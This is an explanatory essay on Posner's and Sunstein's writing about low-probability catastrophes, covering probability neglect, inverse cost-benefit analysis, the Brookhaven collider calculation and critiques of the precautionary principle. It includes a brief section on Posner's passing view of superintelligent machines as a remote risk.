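# Posner and Sunstein on Low-Probability Catastrophes: Probability Neglect, Precaution and Cost-Benefit Analysis, and Their Use in the AI Debate

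## Why people ignore some improbable disasters and overreact to others

In the 2000s, the American legal scholars Richard Posner and Cass Sunstein wrote about unlikely disasters that would be enormous if they happened. Posner was a judge on the federal court of appeals for the Seventh Circuit and a leading figure in the economic analysis of law, the practice of judging legal rules by whether they use resources efficiently. Sunstein was a law professor at the University of Chicago, where Posner also lectured, and later ran the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews federal regulations.

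In three books, Posner and Sunstein consider how much a government should spend against a very unlikely disaster, given that people judge such risks badly. In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), Posner applied economics to these disasters and concluded that governments neglect them. Sunstein's *Laws of Fear* (2005) is mostly about public fear that exceeds the danger, and in it he proposed giving more decisions to experts largely insulated from politics. In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), he treated both panic and utter neglect as errors, with terrorism and climate change as his main cases.

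### Expected cost and precaution

The expected cost of a disaster is its probability multiplied by the size of the loss. A disaster that has a one-in-a-million chance of happening each year and would do $100 trillion of damage has an expected cost of $100 million a year. Cost-benefit analysis means comparing the expected costs and benefits of policies, usually in money, and choosing the option with the largest net benefit. A program that halved the chance of this disaster would be worth $50 million a year, so it would pass the test if it cost $30 million a year, even though the money would look wasted in almost every year because no disaster had occurred.

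An agency could reach a different answer by calling the risk *de minimis*, so small that it may count as zero, and spending nothing. Or it could follow the precautionary principle. Under the weak form, uncertainty about a harm is no reason to postpone protection against it. The strong form bars an activity until someone shows that it is safe. Sunstein thinks this requirement, taken literally, would forbid everything.

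### Probability neglect

In *Probability Neglect*, an essay published in the *Yale Law Journal* in the year after the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters, Sunstein (2002) argued that people commonly fail to weigh a possible loss by its probability. When a risk stirs strong emotions, he wrote, "people tend to focus on the adverse outcome, not on its likelihood." He claimed that they still respond to changes in the odds, but much less than they should. On the standard economic view, the amount a person will pay to remove a small risk should rise nearly in proportion to its probability, so removing a risk that is ten times as likely should be worth about ten times as much.

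The clearest evidence in the essay is a study by Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*. They asked people how much they would pay to avoid an imaginary experiment that carried some chance of a bad outcome. The outcome was either a "short, painful, but not dangerous electric shock" or a $20 penalty, and the chance was 1%, 99% or 100%, depending on the group. The median payment to avoid the penalty rose from $1 at 1% to $18 at 99%, while the median to avoid the shock rose only from $7 to $10. If avoiding a nearly certain shock is worth $10, avoiding a 1% chance of one should be worth about ten cents, but the median payment was seventy times that.

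Sunstein then ran an experiment of his own on eighty-three law students at the University of Chicago. He asked for the most they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water, and gave them seven boxes to choose from, running from $0 to $800 or more. The students fell at random into four groups. The risk was either 1 in 1,000,000 or 1 in 100,000, and the question either left the cancer undescribed or called it "very gruesome and intensely painful," with a phrase about what it does to the internal organs. These were the average answers, with medians in parentheses:

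| Risk eliminated | Plain question | Gruesome question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $71.25 ($25) | $132.95 ($100) |
| 1 in 100,000 | $194.44 ($100) | $241.30 ($100) |

Sunstein predicted that a tenfold difference in risk would matter far less to students who read the gruesome version of the question. The average amount students would pay rose by 173% with the plain version and by 81% with the gruesome one. But the gap between those increases was not statistically significant, with only about twenty students in each group, and the increases were similar in dollars ($123 and $108). Sunstein calls the result "highly suggestive," which seems too strong. The firmer finding is that, across both versions, a tenfold increase in risk little more than doubled what students would pay, and this effect was statistically significant.

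The essay cites other studies in which people responded little to differences in probability. Howard Kunreuther and his co-authors found that people would pay the same average insurance premium against risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million. In a study of road injuries, people would pay only 20% more to cut the risk by 12 in 100,000 than to cut it by 4 in 100,000. This may be partly because hardly anyone has a feel for such numbers, so each one seems merely "small" when seen alone. Yet several studies showed the same people different risks and still found little difference in their responses.

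Sunstein also cited a study to support his further claim that emotion makes matters worse. It compared nuclear waste, which outrages people, with radon, which mostly does not. When the risks were identical, people saw nuclear waste as a much greater threat. Outrage affected their answers about as much as a 4,000-fold difference in risk.

Later tests of the emotional claim are mixed. *Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018), a large project to replicate well-known psychology experiments, repeated another experiment from Rottenstreich and Hsee's paper, in which forty people chose between a kiss from a favorite movie star and $50. In the original, 70% preferred the kiss when they had a 1% chance of winning the prize, and 35% preferred it when the prize was certain. Among 7,218 new participants, the figures were 47% and 51%, a small difference in the opposite direction. The replication atlas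 kept by FORRT, an open-science group, lists no other attempt to replicate any part of the paper.

That failure involved a kiss rather than a shock, however, so it is better evidence about pleasant prospects than about dread. *Money does not stink* is closer to the original case. It had people gamble with real consequences, risking either a foul smell or the loss of the sum they had said they would pay to avoid it. They were less sensitive to the odds when the smell was at stake. The effect of unpleasant emotion is therefore probably real, but the $7 and $10 figures don't deserve much weight.

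Probability neglect differs from the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. After an earthquake, more people buy earthquake insurance, and the share who have it then falls steadily as memories fade. Their estimate of the danger rises and falls, though the danger itself presumably does not. Someone who neglects probability may estimate the danger correctly but not act on that estimate. In Sunstein's example, a person agrees after an air crash that the statistical risk of flying is exceedingly small, but takes the train anyway. Sunstein concedes that in practice it is often hard to know which of the two explains a person's behavior.

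A government can correct a bad estimate of a risk with better statistics, but statistics do little for people who are not using an estimate. They may even increase fear. Sunstein cites studies in which people grew more worried after discussing a remote risk, although most of what they heard was credible reassurance. An official who wants to calm the public may do better to change the subject, as President Bush did after September 11 when he presented flying as a patriotic act instead of discussing the odds. If nothing reduces the fear, Sunstein allows that regulation may still be justified, provided that its benefits exceed its costs, because fear is itself a harm even when the danger is slight.

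### Risks that people treat as zero

A poor understanding of small probabilities can also lead people to ignore risks. Sunstein thinks that people tend to sort situations into "safe" and "unsafe" and act accordingly. In insurance experiments, people pay little or nothing to cover a risk below some threshold, but far more than the expected loss to cover a risk above it. When researchers in one study put the chance of dying in a car accident at 0.00000025 per trip, 90% of those they asked said they would not wear a seat belt. That chance is one in four million per trip, or about one in a hundred over 40,000 trips.

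For an individual, ignoring a very small risk can be sensible, since time is limited and it is hard to distinguish one small risk from another. A regulator has less excuse for doing so. Sunstein gives the example of a 1 in 500,000 risk, which hardly merits one person's attention. If 200 million people face that risk, on average 400 of them will suffer the harm.

Insurance studies give a rough idea of how common indifference to improbable disasters is. Mankai, Marchand and Le (2024), in *Valuing Insurance Against Small Probability Risks*, pooled 38 studies of what people say they would pay to insure against unlikely material losses. The average was 87% of the expected loss, and it was only 64% in surveys, as opposed to laboratory experiments. Anyone who dislikes risk should be willing to pay more than 100%. But they warn that their overall average is not reliably different from the expected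 loss, so it is weak evidence that people generally neglect such risks. It isn't evidence of good judgment either, because the same average could come from some people offering nothing and others offering far too much. Offers were also higher relative to the expected loss when the probability was very small, as one would expect if people hardly adjust their offers as the odds shrink.

Posner relies less on laboratory experiments to explain why people neglect improbable disasters. According to *Anti-Prognostication*, Stone's (2005) review of *Catastrophe*, Posner attributes much of this neglect to people not understanding science. He cites surveys in which only a third of American adults knew what a molecule is and 39% believed that astrology is scientific, and he adds that technical vocabulary confuses even those who try to follow. He also argues that people are eager to dismiss the dangers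 of science because it has done them a great deal of good.

"After enough false prophecies of doom, people stop paying attention," Posner writes. During the 1991 Gulf War, for example, the astronomer Carl Sagan predicted on television that burning oil fields would have effects much like those of the 1815 eruption of Tambora, which led to a year without a summer and failed harvests on two continents, but no such year followed. Science fiction writers and filmmakers who hope to draw serious attention to a danger also often overstate it. Stone takes this as a cause of exaggerated fear, but it would plausibly lead to neglect as well, because people who know a danger mainly from the movies are used to not believing in it.

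Stone finds it somewhat ironic that Posner needed psychology in *Catastrophe*, since he had long been skeptical of behavioral economics, the study of how real people depart from rational choice. Posner had once written that rats are "at least as rational as human beings" if rationality means achieving one's ends at least cost. His account in *Catastrophe* fits well with Sunstein's thresholds. Sunstein describes how people round a risk down to zero, and Posner gives reasons why they would so often do this with dangers from new technology in particular. Both men see cost-benefit analysis as the corrective.

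### Error or judgment?

Judging a fear excessive requires knowing the true odds. On February 28, 2020, Sunstein published a column that attributed American worry about the coronavirus to probability neglect. A month later, the United States had a major outbreak. The decision theory paper *What are we weighting for?* (2020) uses the episode to argue that giving extra weight to rare events can be prudent.

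Suppose an event occurs once in a thousand observations and a person has made only a hundred. She will almost always have seen it once or not at all, so she will estimate its frequency as either zero or 1%, which is ten times too high. The rarer the event, the larger the error relative to the estimate. A cautious person who adds a margin for error to every estimate will therefore inflate small probabilities the most, and she will look irrational to an observer with better data.

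This explanation fits the coronavirus case, because nobody knew the odds in February 2020. Sunstein himself grants in his essay that people who cannot assign probabilities at all might do well to focus on the worst case. The explanation fits the electric shock experiment less well, because the experimenters stated the odds, which were the same for the shock as for the penalty.

*Fear of Democracy* (2006), a review of *Laws of Fear* in the *Harvard Law Review* by Dan Kahan, Paul Slovic and colleagues, made a more political objection. Kahan is a law professor at Yale, and Slovic is a psychologist whose research on risk Sunstein cites throughout. They and their co-authors accused Sunstein of leaving out cultural cognition, the tendency of people to form beliefs about risk that reflect and reinforce their view of how society should be. They proposed replacing his model of the citizen as an "irrational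 weigher," who weighs costs and benefits badly, with that of a "cultural evaluator," whose fear of guns or nuclear power reflects the kind of society they want. They argued that their model better explains why individuals differ so much over risk, why experts disagree with one another and why the politics gets so bitter. If fears express values, giving decisions to insulated experts does more than correct the public's mistakes, because it also cuts the law off from what the public cares about.

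Sunstein (2006), in *Misfearing*, replied that cultural cognition does not rival his account because it is a product of bounded rationality, the ordinary limits on how well people reason. He argued that cultural groups disagree about the facts largely because people pick up beliefs from those around them. He said officials should respect the public's values, but that it is "hardly undemocratic for them to ignore people's errors of fact." Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, answered that a genuine commitment to democracy forbids dismissing popular views of risk in this way.

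One part of the dispute could be tested. If cultural disagreement comes from hasty, intuitive thinking, careful reasoners should agree more with experts and with each other. After ten years of research, Kahan reported in the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2016) that they do not. In several studies, the people who scored highest on measures of reflective reasoning were the most polarized on climate change, fracking and carrying concealed handguns.

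This objection seriously weakens Sunstein's explanation of where cultural disagreement comes from, but it does not make the beliefs true. When reflective people hold opposite views about whether the climate is warming, at least one side has a fact wrong, so Sunstein's point about errors of fact still holds. The objection is strongest on long-running controversies in which people already know which side they are on. It hardly applies to somebody who would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a shock, or to a hazard so obscure that neither side has taken it up.

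## Posner's method for putting numbers on catastrophe

Many of the hazards in *Catastrophe* were obscure when Posner wrote about them. He sorted them into natural disasters, scientific accidents, unintended effects of ordinary activity and deliberate attacks. After screening them, he kept one of each kind: an asteroid strike, a particle accelerator that destroys the Earth, abrupt global warming and bioterrorism. Parson (2007) reports in *The Big One*, a long review for economists, that Posner excluded a hazard if it was too small, as he thought natural pandemics were, or if it would take decades of scientific progress to become a real threat.

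Posner also wants a cutoff below which officials ignore a threat, because studying it would take more attention than it is worth. This resembles a *de minimis* rule, except that it depends on expected cost and not on probability alone. He applies it to comets, since only about 1% as many comets as asteroids come close enough to threaten the Earth. Stone replies that there may be a large population of comets too dark for astronomers to see. Even without them, ignoring comets looks hasty, because Posner puts the expected cost of asteroids at $12 billion a year, and 1% of that is $120 million a year if comets do similar damage.

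### The price of extinction

To compare a catastrophe with the cost of preventing it, Posner needs to put a dollar value on lives. Economists use the value of a statistical life, which is what people pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of the cut. If someone pays $70 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, the implied value is $7 million, which is about the median for American workers in the research he cites.

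Posner values each life at only $50,000 when he estimates the cost of extinction. His main reason is that people accept very small risks for negligible benefits, and extinction in any given year is less likely than the smallest risks in the research. About six billion people were alive when he wrote. He doubles that number as a crude allowance for future generations, and 12 billion lives at $50,000 each come to $600 trillion.

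Posner's doubling is a compromise between two ways of valuing future lives whose results he disliked. Discounting future lives at 5% a year would make one death next year count for more than a billion deaths in 500 years. If he instead counted every future person equally until the Sun destroys the Earth, the present generation would have to give up nearly everything for them.

The cut to $50,000 is harder to defend. Parson finds none of Posner's arguments for it "remotely persuasive." Ignoring tiny risks is one of the errors Posner wrote the book to correct, so it is odd to build that error into the value of a life. He also reasons from large risks, where the value of life clearly does change: almost anyone would want far more than $7 million per unit of risk to play Russian roulette. But the formula he offers to illustrate this, in which avoiding a risk *r* is worth *r*/(1−*r*)¹⁰, does not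 support the cut. Under the formula, avoiding each unit of risk is worth about six times as much at 1 in 6 as at very low risks. Below 1 in 1,000 the value per unit is almost constant, so the formula gives no reason to value a life less at 1 in 10 million than at 1 in 100,000.

The cut also has the strange result that killing a quarter of humanity is valued as a loss five times as large as killing everyone. For an asteroid that would kill 1.5 billion people, Posner uses $2 million a life because the risk is larger, which brings the loss to $3 quadrillion.

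### Working backward from a budget

Often nobody knows how likely a disaster is, so Posner uses inverse cost-benefit analysis, which divides current spending against the disaster by the loss it would cause. He writes expected cost as *C* = *PL* and solves for the probability, *P* = *C*/*L*. A government that spends $1 billion a year against a possible loss of $100 billion is acting as if the chance were 1%. If other evidence suggests the chance is far higher, the government may be spending too little.

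Posner's chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic, applies the method to bioterrorism. The United States was spending about $2 billion a year to defend against it. Posner valued each life at $7 million, so an attack that killed 100 million Americans would cost $700 trillion, which he raised to $1 quadrillion to cover other damage. Dividing the spending by this loss gives an implied probability of 1 in 500,000 a year. Posner thought this probability was too low, though he had no firm estimate of his own.

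Parson mainly objects that Posner's ratio compares total spending with total loss, when the right level of spending depends on what the next dollar achieves. Suppose that spending *E* lowers the probability *P* of a disaster that would cause a loss *L*, and that 1% more spending always lowers *P* by *a*%. Spending plus expected loss is then smallest when *E*/*L* = *aP*, so Posner's ratio gives the true probability only if *a* is 1. If *a* is 0.1, a government that spends the right amount will appear to be spending a tenth of what it should, and if nothing can reduce the risk, it should spend nothing.

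Posner concedes the point in his chapter and calls the result "just a clue." He notes that spending $1 billion might cut an expected cost from $10 billion to $500 million, and that spending a second billion to remove the remaining $500 million would be a waste.

The clue is useful when the gap is very large, as it is with asteroids. A British task force had estimated a 1 in 250,000 chance each year of a strike that would kill 1.5 billion people, which makes the expected cost $12 billion a year. NASA was spending $3.9 million a year on cataloging dangerous objects, about one three-thousandth as much. For that to be the right budget, doubling it would have to reduce the expected loss by only about 0.02%. This is hard to believe, because a catalog could give years of warning. Even at $50,000 a life, the expected cost would be $300 million a year, 77 times the budget.

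The method is little help when the probability implied by spending is close to the estimated risk. Parson corrected several of Posner's inputs for abrupt climate change, including a tenfold arithmetic error, and found that American spending implied a chance of about 1 in 10,000 a year. That fell within his own range for the true risk, so by this test the spending might have been about right.

Posner uses a looser method, the tolerable-windows approach, when costs and benefits are uncertain. Officials look for a range of spending that is "neither grossly inadequate nor grossly excessive" and stay within it. For species loss, he would freeze seeds before imposing tight limits on land use, because freezing seeds is cheap and preserves much of what might be lost.

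Posner also proposes a modest version of the precautionary principle. People in rich countries seem to gain little happiness from more wealth, so making them richer is unlikely to justify a higher risk of catastrophe. Parson thinks this may well be right, but Posner never says how much weight to give it or when he is using it.

### The Brookhaven collider

Posner's fullest calculation concerns the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, or RHIC, which opened in 2000 at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island. It smashed gold nuclei together to study matter as it existed just after the Big Bang. A few people worried that it might make a strangelet, a particle of strange matter. If strangelets were stable and negatively charged, one could fuse with the nuclei around it, convert them into strange matter and keep growing until the Earth was a dense sphere about a hundred meters across. Most physicists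 thought this practically impossible.

RHIC cost $600 million to build, and Posner expected it to run for ten years at $130 million a year. He valued its benefits at $250 million a year, which he called a "wild guess." At a discount rate of 3%, a dollar a year for ten years is worth $8.53 today, so the running costs are worth $1.1 billion and the benefits $2.1 billion. Adding the construction cost brings total costs to $1.7 billion. If there were no risk of extinction, the collider's net benefit would be about $400 million.

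Posner then assumed a 1 in 10 million chance each year that the collider would end the world. Multiplying that by $600 trillion gives an expected cost of $60 million a year, or about $500 million over the ten years. With this cost included, the collider has a net loss of about $100 million, and he concluded that it should close, at least temporarily.

This verdict is narrow. The surplus before counting extinction is $424 million, equivalent to just under $50 million a year for ten years. Dividing the annual figure by $600 trillion gives a break-even risk of roughly 1 in 12 million a year, below which the collider passes the cost-benefit test.

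Posner's figure of 1 in 10 million is too imprecise to settle the matter. Two groups of physicists had calculated upper limits on the risk, partly from the Moon's survival under cosmic rays. The limit from a group at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, was equivalent to 1 in 500 million a year. One of several limits from Brookhaven's own team was about 1 in 5 million, and Posner picked a number in between. Because these are upper limits and not estimates, both groups' results are consistent with a risk of zero, as the Cambridge physicist Kent (2003) pointed out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*.

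The table gives the collider's net value under different assumptions about the risk and the value of a life. The other figures are Posner's.

| Annual risk of extinction | $50,000 a life | $2 million a life | $7 million a life |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +$424 million | +$424 million | +$424 million |
| 1 in 500 million | +$413 million | +$14 million | −$1.0 billion |
| 1 in 10 million | −$88 million | −$20 billion | −$71 billion |

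With CERN's limit, the collider passes the cost-benefit test easily if a life is valued at $50,000 and fails badly at $7 million. The $7 million figure is American and too high for the world, because richer people pay more for safety, but at $2 million, the value Posner used for asteroids, the project roughly breaks even. The result depends just as much on the guess about benefits. If they are $200 million a year, the collider barely covers its costs with no risk, and above about $260 million it passes even with the risk Posner assumed. He suspected that the true benefit was lower than his guess, because the research mainly satisfied physicists' curiosity.

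So the calculation doesn't show whether RHIC should have closed. It does force people to ask what the research was worth to the public that paid for it, which Parson counts in its favor. Brookhaven ran the collider for about twenty-five years and then retired it to make way for a new one. The Earth's survival is hardly evidence against Posner's guess, since at 1 in 10 million a year the chance of disaster over twenty-five years was only 1 in 400,000.

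### How small a risk has to be

Kent asked how improbable a catastrophe must be before an experiment may go ahead, and he thought nobody had seriously examined the question. The CERN group had called its limit on the risk "safe and stringent." Over ten years that limit was 1 in 50 million, which amounts to 120 expected deaths in a population of six billion. Kent argued that no government would approve a collider certain to kill 120 people. If society is averse to risk, a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certain loss of the same expected number of lives.

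He then compared the collider with nuclear waste. Under British guidelines, operators of waste sites were supposed to keep reducing the risk of serious harm until it was below one in a million a year. Such accidents would typically kill fewer than ten people. An equally strict limit for an accident that would kill six billion would be about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, or one in a million billion. Counting the 10¹⁷ people who might live in the next billion years lowers the limit to 10⁻²². Posner's break-even risk is some 80 million times higher than even the 10⁻¹⁵ limit.

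Kent accepts in part the objection that these limits ignore the experiment's benefits. A rule for nuclear waste may be strict because safety there is fairly cheap. His argument about the 120 deaths is better because it already allows for the benefits. He argues that people would refuse that trade even knowing what the collider might discover. Whether the collider's surplus outweighs those deaths depends heavily on the value Posner assigns to a life. At $50,000 each, 120 deaths cost $6 million, far less than the surplus. At $7 million each, they cost $840 million, about twice the surplus.

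It may be impossible to show that a risk is as small as Kent asks. In an earlier paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), he warned that even a one-in-a-million chance of error is alarmingly high when the aim is to rule out a global catastrophe. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the improbable*, argued more generally that a tiny probability is only as reliable as the argument that produced it, using the safety case for CERN's Large Hadron Collider as their example. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a safety argument is wrong, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is. The possible error then adds 1 in 10 million to the risk, which is enough to justify closing RHIC on Posner's figures.

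Parson concludes that Posner was right that these risks are neglected, but that his common framework is "so rough as to be nearly useless." That criticism is fair for the collider but too harsh for asteroids, where no plausible change to the numbers would reverse the conclusion. For bioterrorism, the method leaves out much of what matters. Parson guessed that the chance of a catastrophic attack was between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 a year, so the case for doing more looks strong. But doing more could mean buying vaccines, keeping some people out of laboratories, censoring research or giving the police new powers. Posner defends some limits on liberty but never includes their cost in his calculation.

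### Superintelligent robots

Posner discusses artificial intelligence only briefly. In Stone's account, he compares robots to genetically modified salmon that escape and outcompete wild salmon. He observes that chess is modeled on war and that computers had beaten the world chess champion, and suggests that robots "several generations from now may be able to beat any nation in a war." He thought such a machine might enslave or destroy humanity, but that the danger was remote because software was the obstacle to matching the human brain.

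Reviewers responded differently to Posner's treatment of AI. Parson lists superintelligent machines among the risks that Posner "quickly dismisses" because they were decades away. Stone thinks Posner correctly identified the danger but underestimated it, and cites the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected computers capable of reasoning by 2030 or 2040. Peter (2005), in *Catastrophe*, a review on the Bayesian Investor blog, was disappointed that AI got so little attention. He guessed that a specialist in law and economics had little to offer on what is mostly an engineering problem.

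These readings are compatible. Posner believed that the machines could be catastrophic and that there was plenty of time, so he did no calculation for them. The unknown probability can't have been the reason, because he thought the probability of bioterrorism was unknowable too and still did a calculation for it. He already had a dollar value for extinction and needed only a figure for spending. Bostrom (2009) notes that Posner also put no number on the risk of extinction from all causes together, calling it only "significant."

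### Who should judge the risk

Posner thought American courts were badly equipped to deal with scientific dangers. He suggested that law students might have to show proficiency in a science, and he proposed a science court with no jury, whose judges would have scientific training and volunteer for its cases. The judge would discuss the evidence at a round table with scientists chosen by a neutral procedure, instead of listening to experts whom the lawyers had hired and coached.

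Posner was ambivalent about creating a science court, and admitted that the closest existing model, a specialized court for patent appeals, had not clearly done better than ordinary courts. Peter thought the patent example was a stronger argument against the idea than Posner allowed, because special interests had come to dominate the patent system. He expected a science court to favor scientific researchers in the same way.

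Peter was somewhat kinder to Posner's proposal for a center to assess and respond to catastrophic risks. Officials who neglect an improbable disaster will usually have left office before it happens, but the center's staff would have to justify their jobs by persuading people that the risks were real. That could correct some of the neglect, though it would also tempt the staff to exaggerate.

What happened at Brookhaven makes Posner's case for neutral review of dangerous experiments his most convincing. The laboratory chose the four physicists who assessed the safety of its collider, RHIC, and Posner thought they had a career interest in its success. In the first version of their report, they described an upper limit of about 1 in 10,000 on the chance of destroying the Earth as leaving "a comfortable margin of error." They withdrew such language after Kent criticized it, but Kent believed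 the government had by then relied partly on the original report in letting the experiments begin. In April 2003, nearly three years after the collider opened, Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the first version. Kent wanted society to agree on acceptable limits on risk in advance, and experts with no stake in an experiment to take part in the debate.

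## Sunstein's case against the precautionary principle, and the narrower principles he defends

To agree on acceptable limits in advance, as Kent wanted, a society needs a rule for deciding when an activity is too dangerous to allow. Many governments have adopted the precautionary principle, and many treaties include it. Sunstein argued in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that the strong form of the principle "leads in no direction at all," whereas critics usually complain that the principle costs too much. He repeated his argument in *Laws of Fear*.

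Sunstein accepts the weak form of the precautionary principle, which the Rio Declaration of 1992 applied to serious or irreversible environmental damage. He argues against the strong form, which the president of Friends of the Earth described to a Senate subcommittee in 2002.

Sunstein's argument runs as follows:

1. The strong principle forbids any step that poses a plausible risk to health, safety or the environment until someone shows that the step is safe.
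2. In most real cases every option poses such a risk, including regulation and doing nothing.
3. Nobody can show that any of these options is safe.
4. So the strong principle forbids them all.

Arsenic in drinking water, the subject of Sunstein's experiment on law students, is an example of this. The Clinton administration wanted to cut the legal limit from 50 parts per billion to 10. In the worst case, the old limit was causing more than a hundred deaths a year, so the strong principle seems to require the new one. But the principle also forbids the new limit, because that could cause deaths too. It would cost over $200 million a year, and some researchers believe that expensive regulation leads to deaths, because people with less money tend to be less healthy. One estimate is a death for every $7.25 million spent, or about 28 deaths a year, while the new limit might save as few as five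 people. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency also warned that the expense could put local water companies out of business and leave their customers to dig wells with even more arsenic in them.

The link between spending and deaths is disputed. Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, a shorter version of the argument, mentions another estimate, one death per $50 million, which would mean only four deaths a year from the arsenic rule. He endorses none of these figures. His argument is that anyone who acts on speculative evidence of deaths from arsenic must also act on speculative evidence of deaths from regulation, so it doesn't depend on the figures being right.

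Regulation can also do harm by keeping something useful off the market. Long testing protects patients from dangerous drugs, but other patients may die while they wait for good ones. Genetically modified crops might damage ecosystems or human health, but banning them might deprive poor countries of cheaper and more nutritious food. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal.

### Why the principle still seems to give guidance

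Sunstein argues that the strong principle forbids everything, and that many people still find it useful because they see only some of the risks. One reason is loss aversion, the tendency to dislike losses far more than gains of the same size are liked. A patient killed by a new drug is an obvious loss, but a patient who dies because the drug is not yet on sale seems only to have missed a benefit. Many people also believe that nature is basically benign, which makes them suspicious of new technology and less wary of natural hazards.

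The availability heuristic and probability neglect also lead people to focus on some risks and overlook others. Plane crashes come to mind more easily than heat waves, so people demand more protection from crashes. During the sniper attacks around Washington in October 2002, people took precautions out of proportion to the danger. Some drove more, which Sunstein thinks is highly likely to have increased their risk.

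Sunstein gives most weight to what he calls system neglect, the failure to consider a regulation's effects beyond the problem it targets. In New York City in 1993, parents demanded that schools remove asbestos insulation, although a child's risk of cancer from it was about a third of the risk of being struck by lightning. The parents changed their minds after the work closed schools for weeks. He also cites a 1998 poll in which 59% of Americans supported the Kyoto Protocol, the treaty to cut greenhouse gas emissions, but 52% said they would not support it if it cost the average household $50 a month.

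Clarke (2010), in *Cognitive bias and the precautionary principle*, argued that this part of the case needs revision. If bias is so pervasive that supporters of precaution overlook whole categories of harm, the officials who draw up a cost-benefit analysis may overlook them too. A checklist of side effects or an outside review would help those officials, but either could help someone applying the precautionary principle just as much.

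### Replies from defenders

Defenders of the precautionary principle say Sunstein's argument applies only to its strong form. He agrees, but thinks the weak form is a truism, useful mainly against people who demand proof of harm before they will act. Nearly a fifth of Americans in the same poll took that position on global warming, wanting no costly steps until they were sure it was really a problem. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* describes the dilemma this creates, in which critics call weak versions of the principle trivial and strong ones incoherent.

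Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends the strong form as a rule about the burden of proof. He proposes a licensing system in which chemical manufacturers would have to show that their products pose no significant risk. This rule isn't paralyzing, because it applies to manufacturers and not to the regulator, which refuses the license if a company fails to make its case.

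Sachs therefore has a good answer to the claim that the strong principle gives no guidance, but Sunstein can still object that the guidance may be bad. A licensing office that examines only the new chemical will not notice if its refusal keeps a more dangerous one in use. Once the office compares the two, it is weighing risks against each other, as Sunstein wanted. So the strong principle gives clear guidance only when regulators ignore some of the relevant risks.

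Another defense of precaution also appeals to psychology, as Sunstein does, but reaches the opposite conclusion. *Uncertainty* (Farber 2012) describes law professor David Dana's view that precaution can correct people's mistakes about probabilities. People may ignore a harm that is spread thinly over a population or lies far in the future, while the cost of preventing it is immediate and obvious. Asbestos is the standard example. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* recounts that regulators often disregarded such dangers for lack of proof, and that by the time the link between asbestos and lung disease was established, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

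Sunstein calls this defense plausible in some settings, but he replies that environmental and health concerns often weigh both for and against a precaution, as with nuclear power. He adds that the people who would lose from a precaution may be just as easy to ignore as those it protects. For example, Europe set strict limits on aflatoxin, a carcinogen found in some foods. Analysts expected the limits to prevent one death a year in the European Union, where 33,000 people a year died of liver cancer. World Bank economists expected them to cut African exports of cereals, dried fruit and nuts to the EU by 64%. So a general presumption in favor of precaution is a poor remedy for neglect, since it protects whichever group the regulator is thinking about.

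### Paying to keep an option open

In 2003, Sunstein urged regulators to consider the full range of risks but offered no other replacement for the precautionary principle. By 2005 he had proposed several. A hostile review of *Laws of Fear* in the magazine *America* lists an anti-catastrophe principle, cost-benefit analysis and libertarian paternalism, which means steering people's choices without taking any away. In *Worst-Case Scenarios* he defended separate principles for irreversible harm and catastrophic harm.

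Under the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, it can be worth paying now to keep the option of preventing an irreversible harm later. Economists call the worth of this flexibility "option value." Suppose a government can approve a modified crop this year or wait a year for the results of a contained trial. The crop would bring $100 million in benefits, but there is a 10% chance that it would spread into wild plants and do $800 million of permanent damage. The trial will show for certain whether this would happen.

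If the government approves the crop now, the expected damage is $80 million and the expected net benefit is $20 million. An ordinary cost-benefit test that compared only approving now with never approving would favor approval. If the government waits, there is a 90% chance that the trial will show the crop to be safe and the country will gain $100 million. Otherwise the government rejects the crop and the country gains nothing. The expected net benefit of waiting is $90 million, so the government should be willing to bear up to $70 million in trial costs and benefits lost during the delay.

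Most of that value depends on the damage being permanent. If the government could recall the crop and repair the damage for $50 million, but lost the crop's benefits, approving it now would have an expected value of $85 million, only $5 million less than waiting. Waiting would add no value if the trial could not reveal anything new.

The principle is harder to apply when delay also does irreversible harm. If people starve during the year of testing, later approval can't undo their deaths. Money spent on a precaution may also be unrecoverable if the danger turns out to be imaginary. Irreversibility is thus a reason to count the value of waiting, but it doesn't always favor blocking an activity.

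### Precautions against catastrophe

Sunstein (2006) defends a Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, under which possible catastrophes justify special precautions against the worst case. He argues that the principle is needed because people sometimes underestimate the expected value of catastrophic losses, politicians delay, and some dangers have no known probability.

In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, according to the review in *City Journal*, Sunstein says that a 1% chance of 10,000 deaths deserves no less attention than a 50% chance of 200 deaths. The expected number of deaths is 100 in both cases, but anyone who treats a 1% chance as zero will prepare only for the smaller disaster. The reviewer replies that 10,000 deaths would be far worse and would affect the public much more strongly. That is a reason to spend more on the larger risk than the expected number of deaths alone would justify.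 Sunstein also considers how the harm from one large loss can spread through a society.

People pay extra to avoid the risk of a large loss. Sunstein notes that most would rather lose $20 for certain than take a 1% chance of losing $1,980, although the expected loss from the gamble is $19.80. A government that shared this attitude would pay more than the expected cost to avoid a catastrophe, but the example does not show how much more.

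Political delay is a problem because officials must impose the costs of precautions immediately, while the benefits may arrive long after they have left office. Climate change is a good example. But acting sooner is not always better, since a politician who postpones an expensive and useless program has done nothing wrong. Sunstein is concerned with delay that the costs and benefits do not justify.

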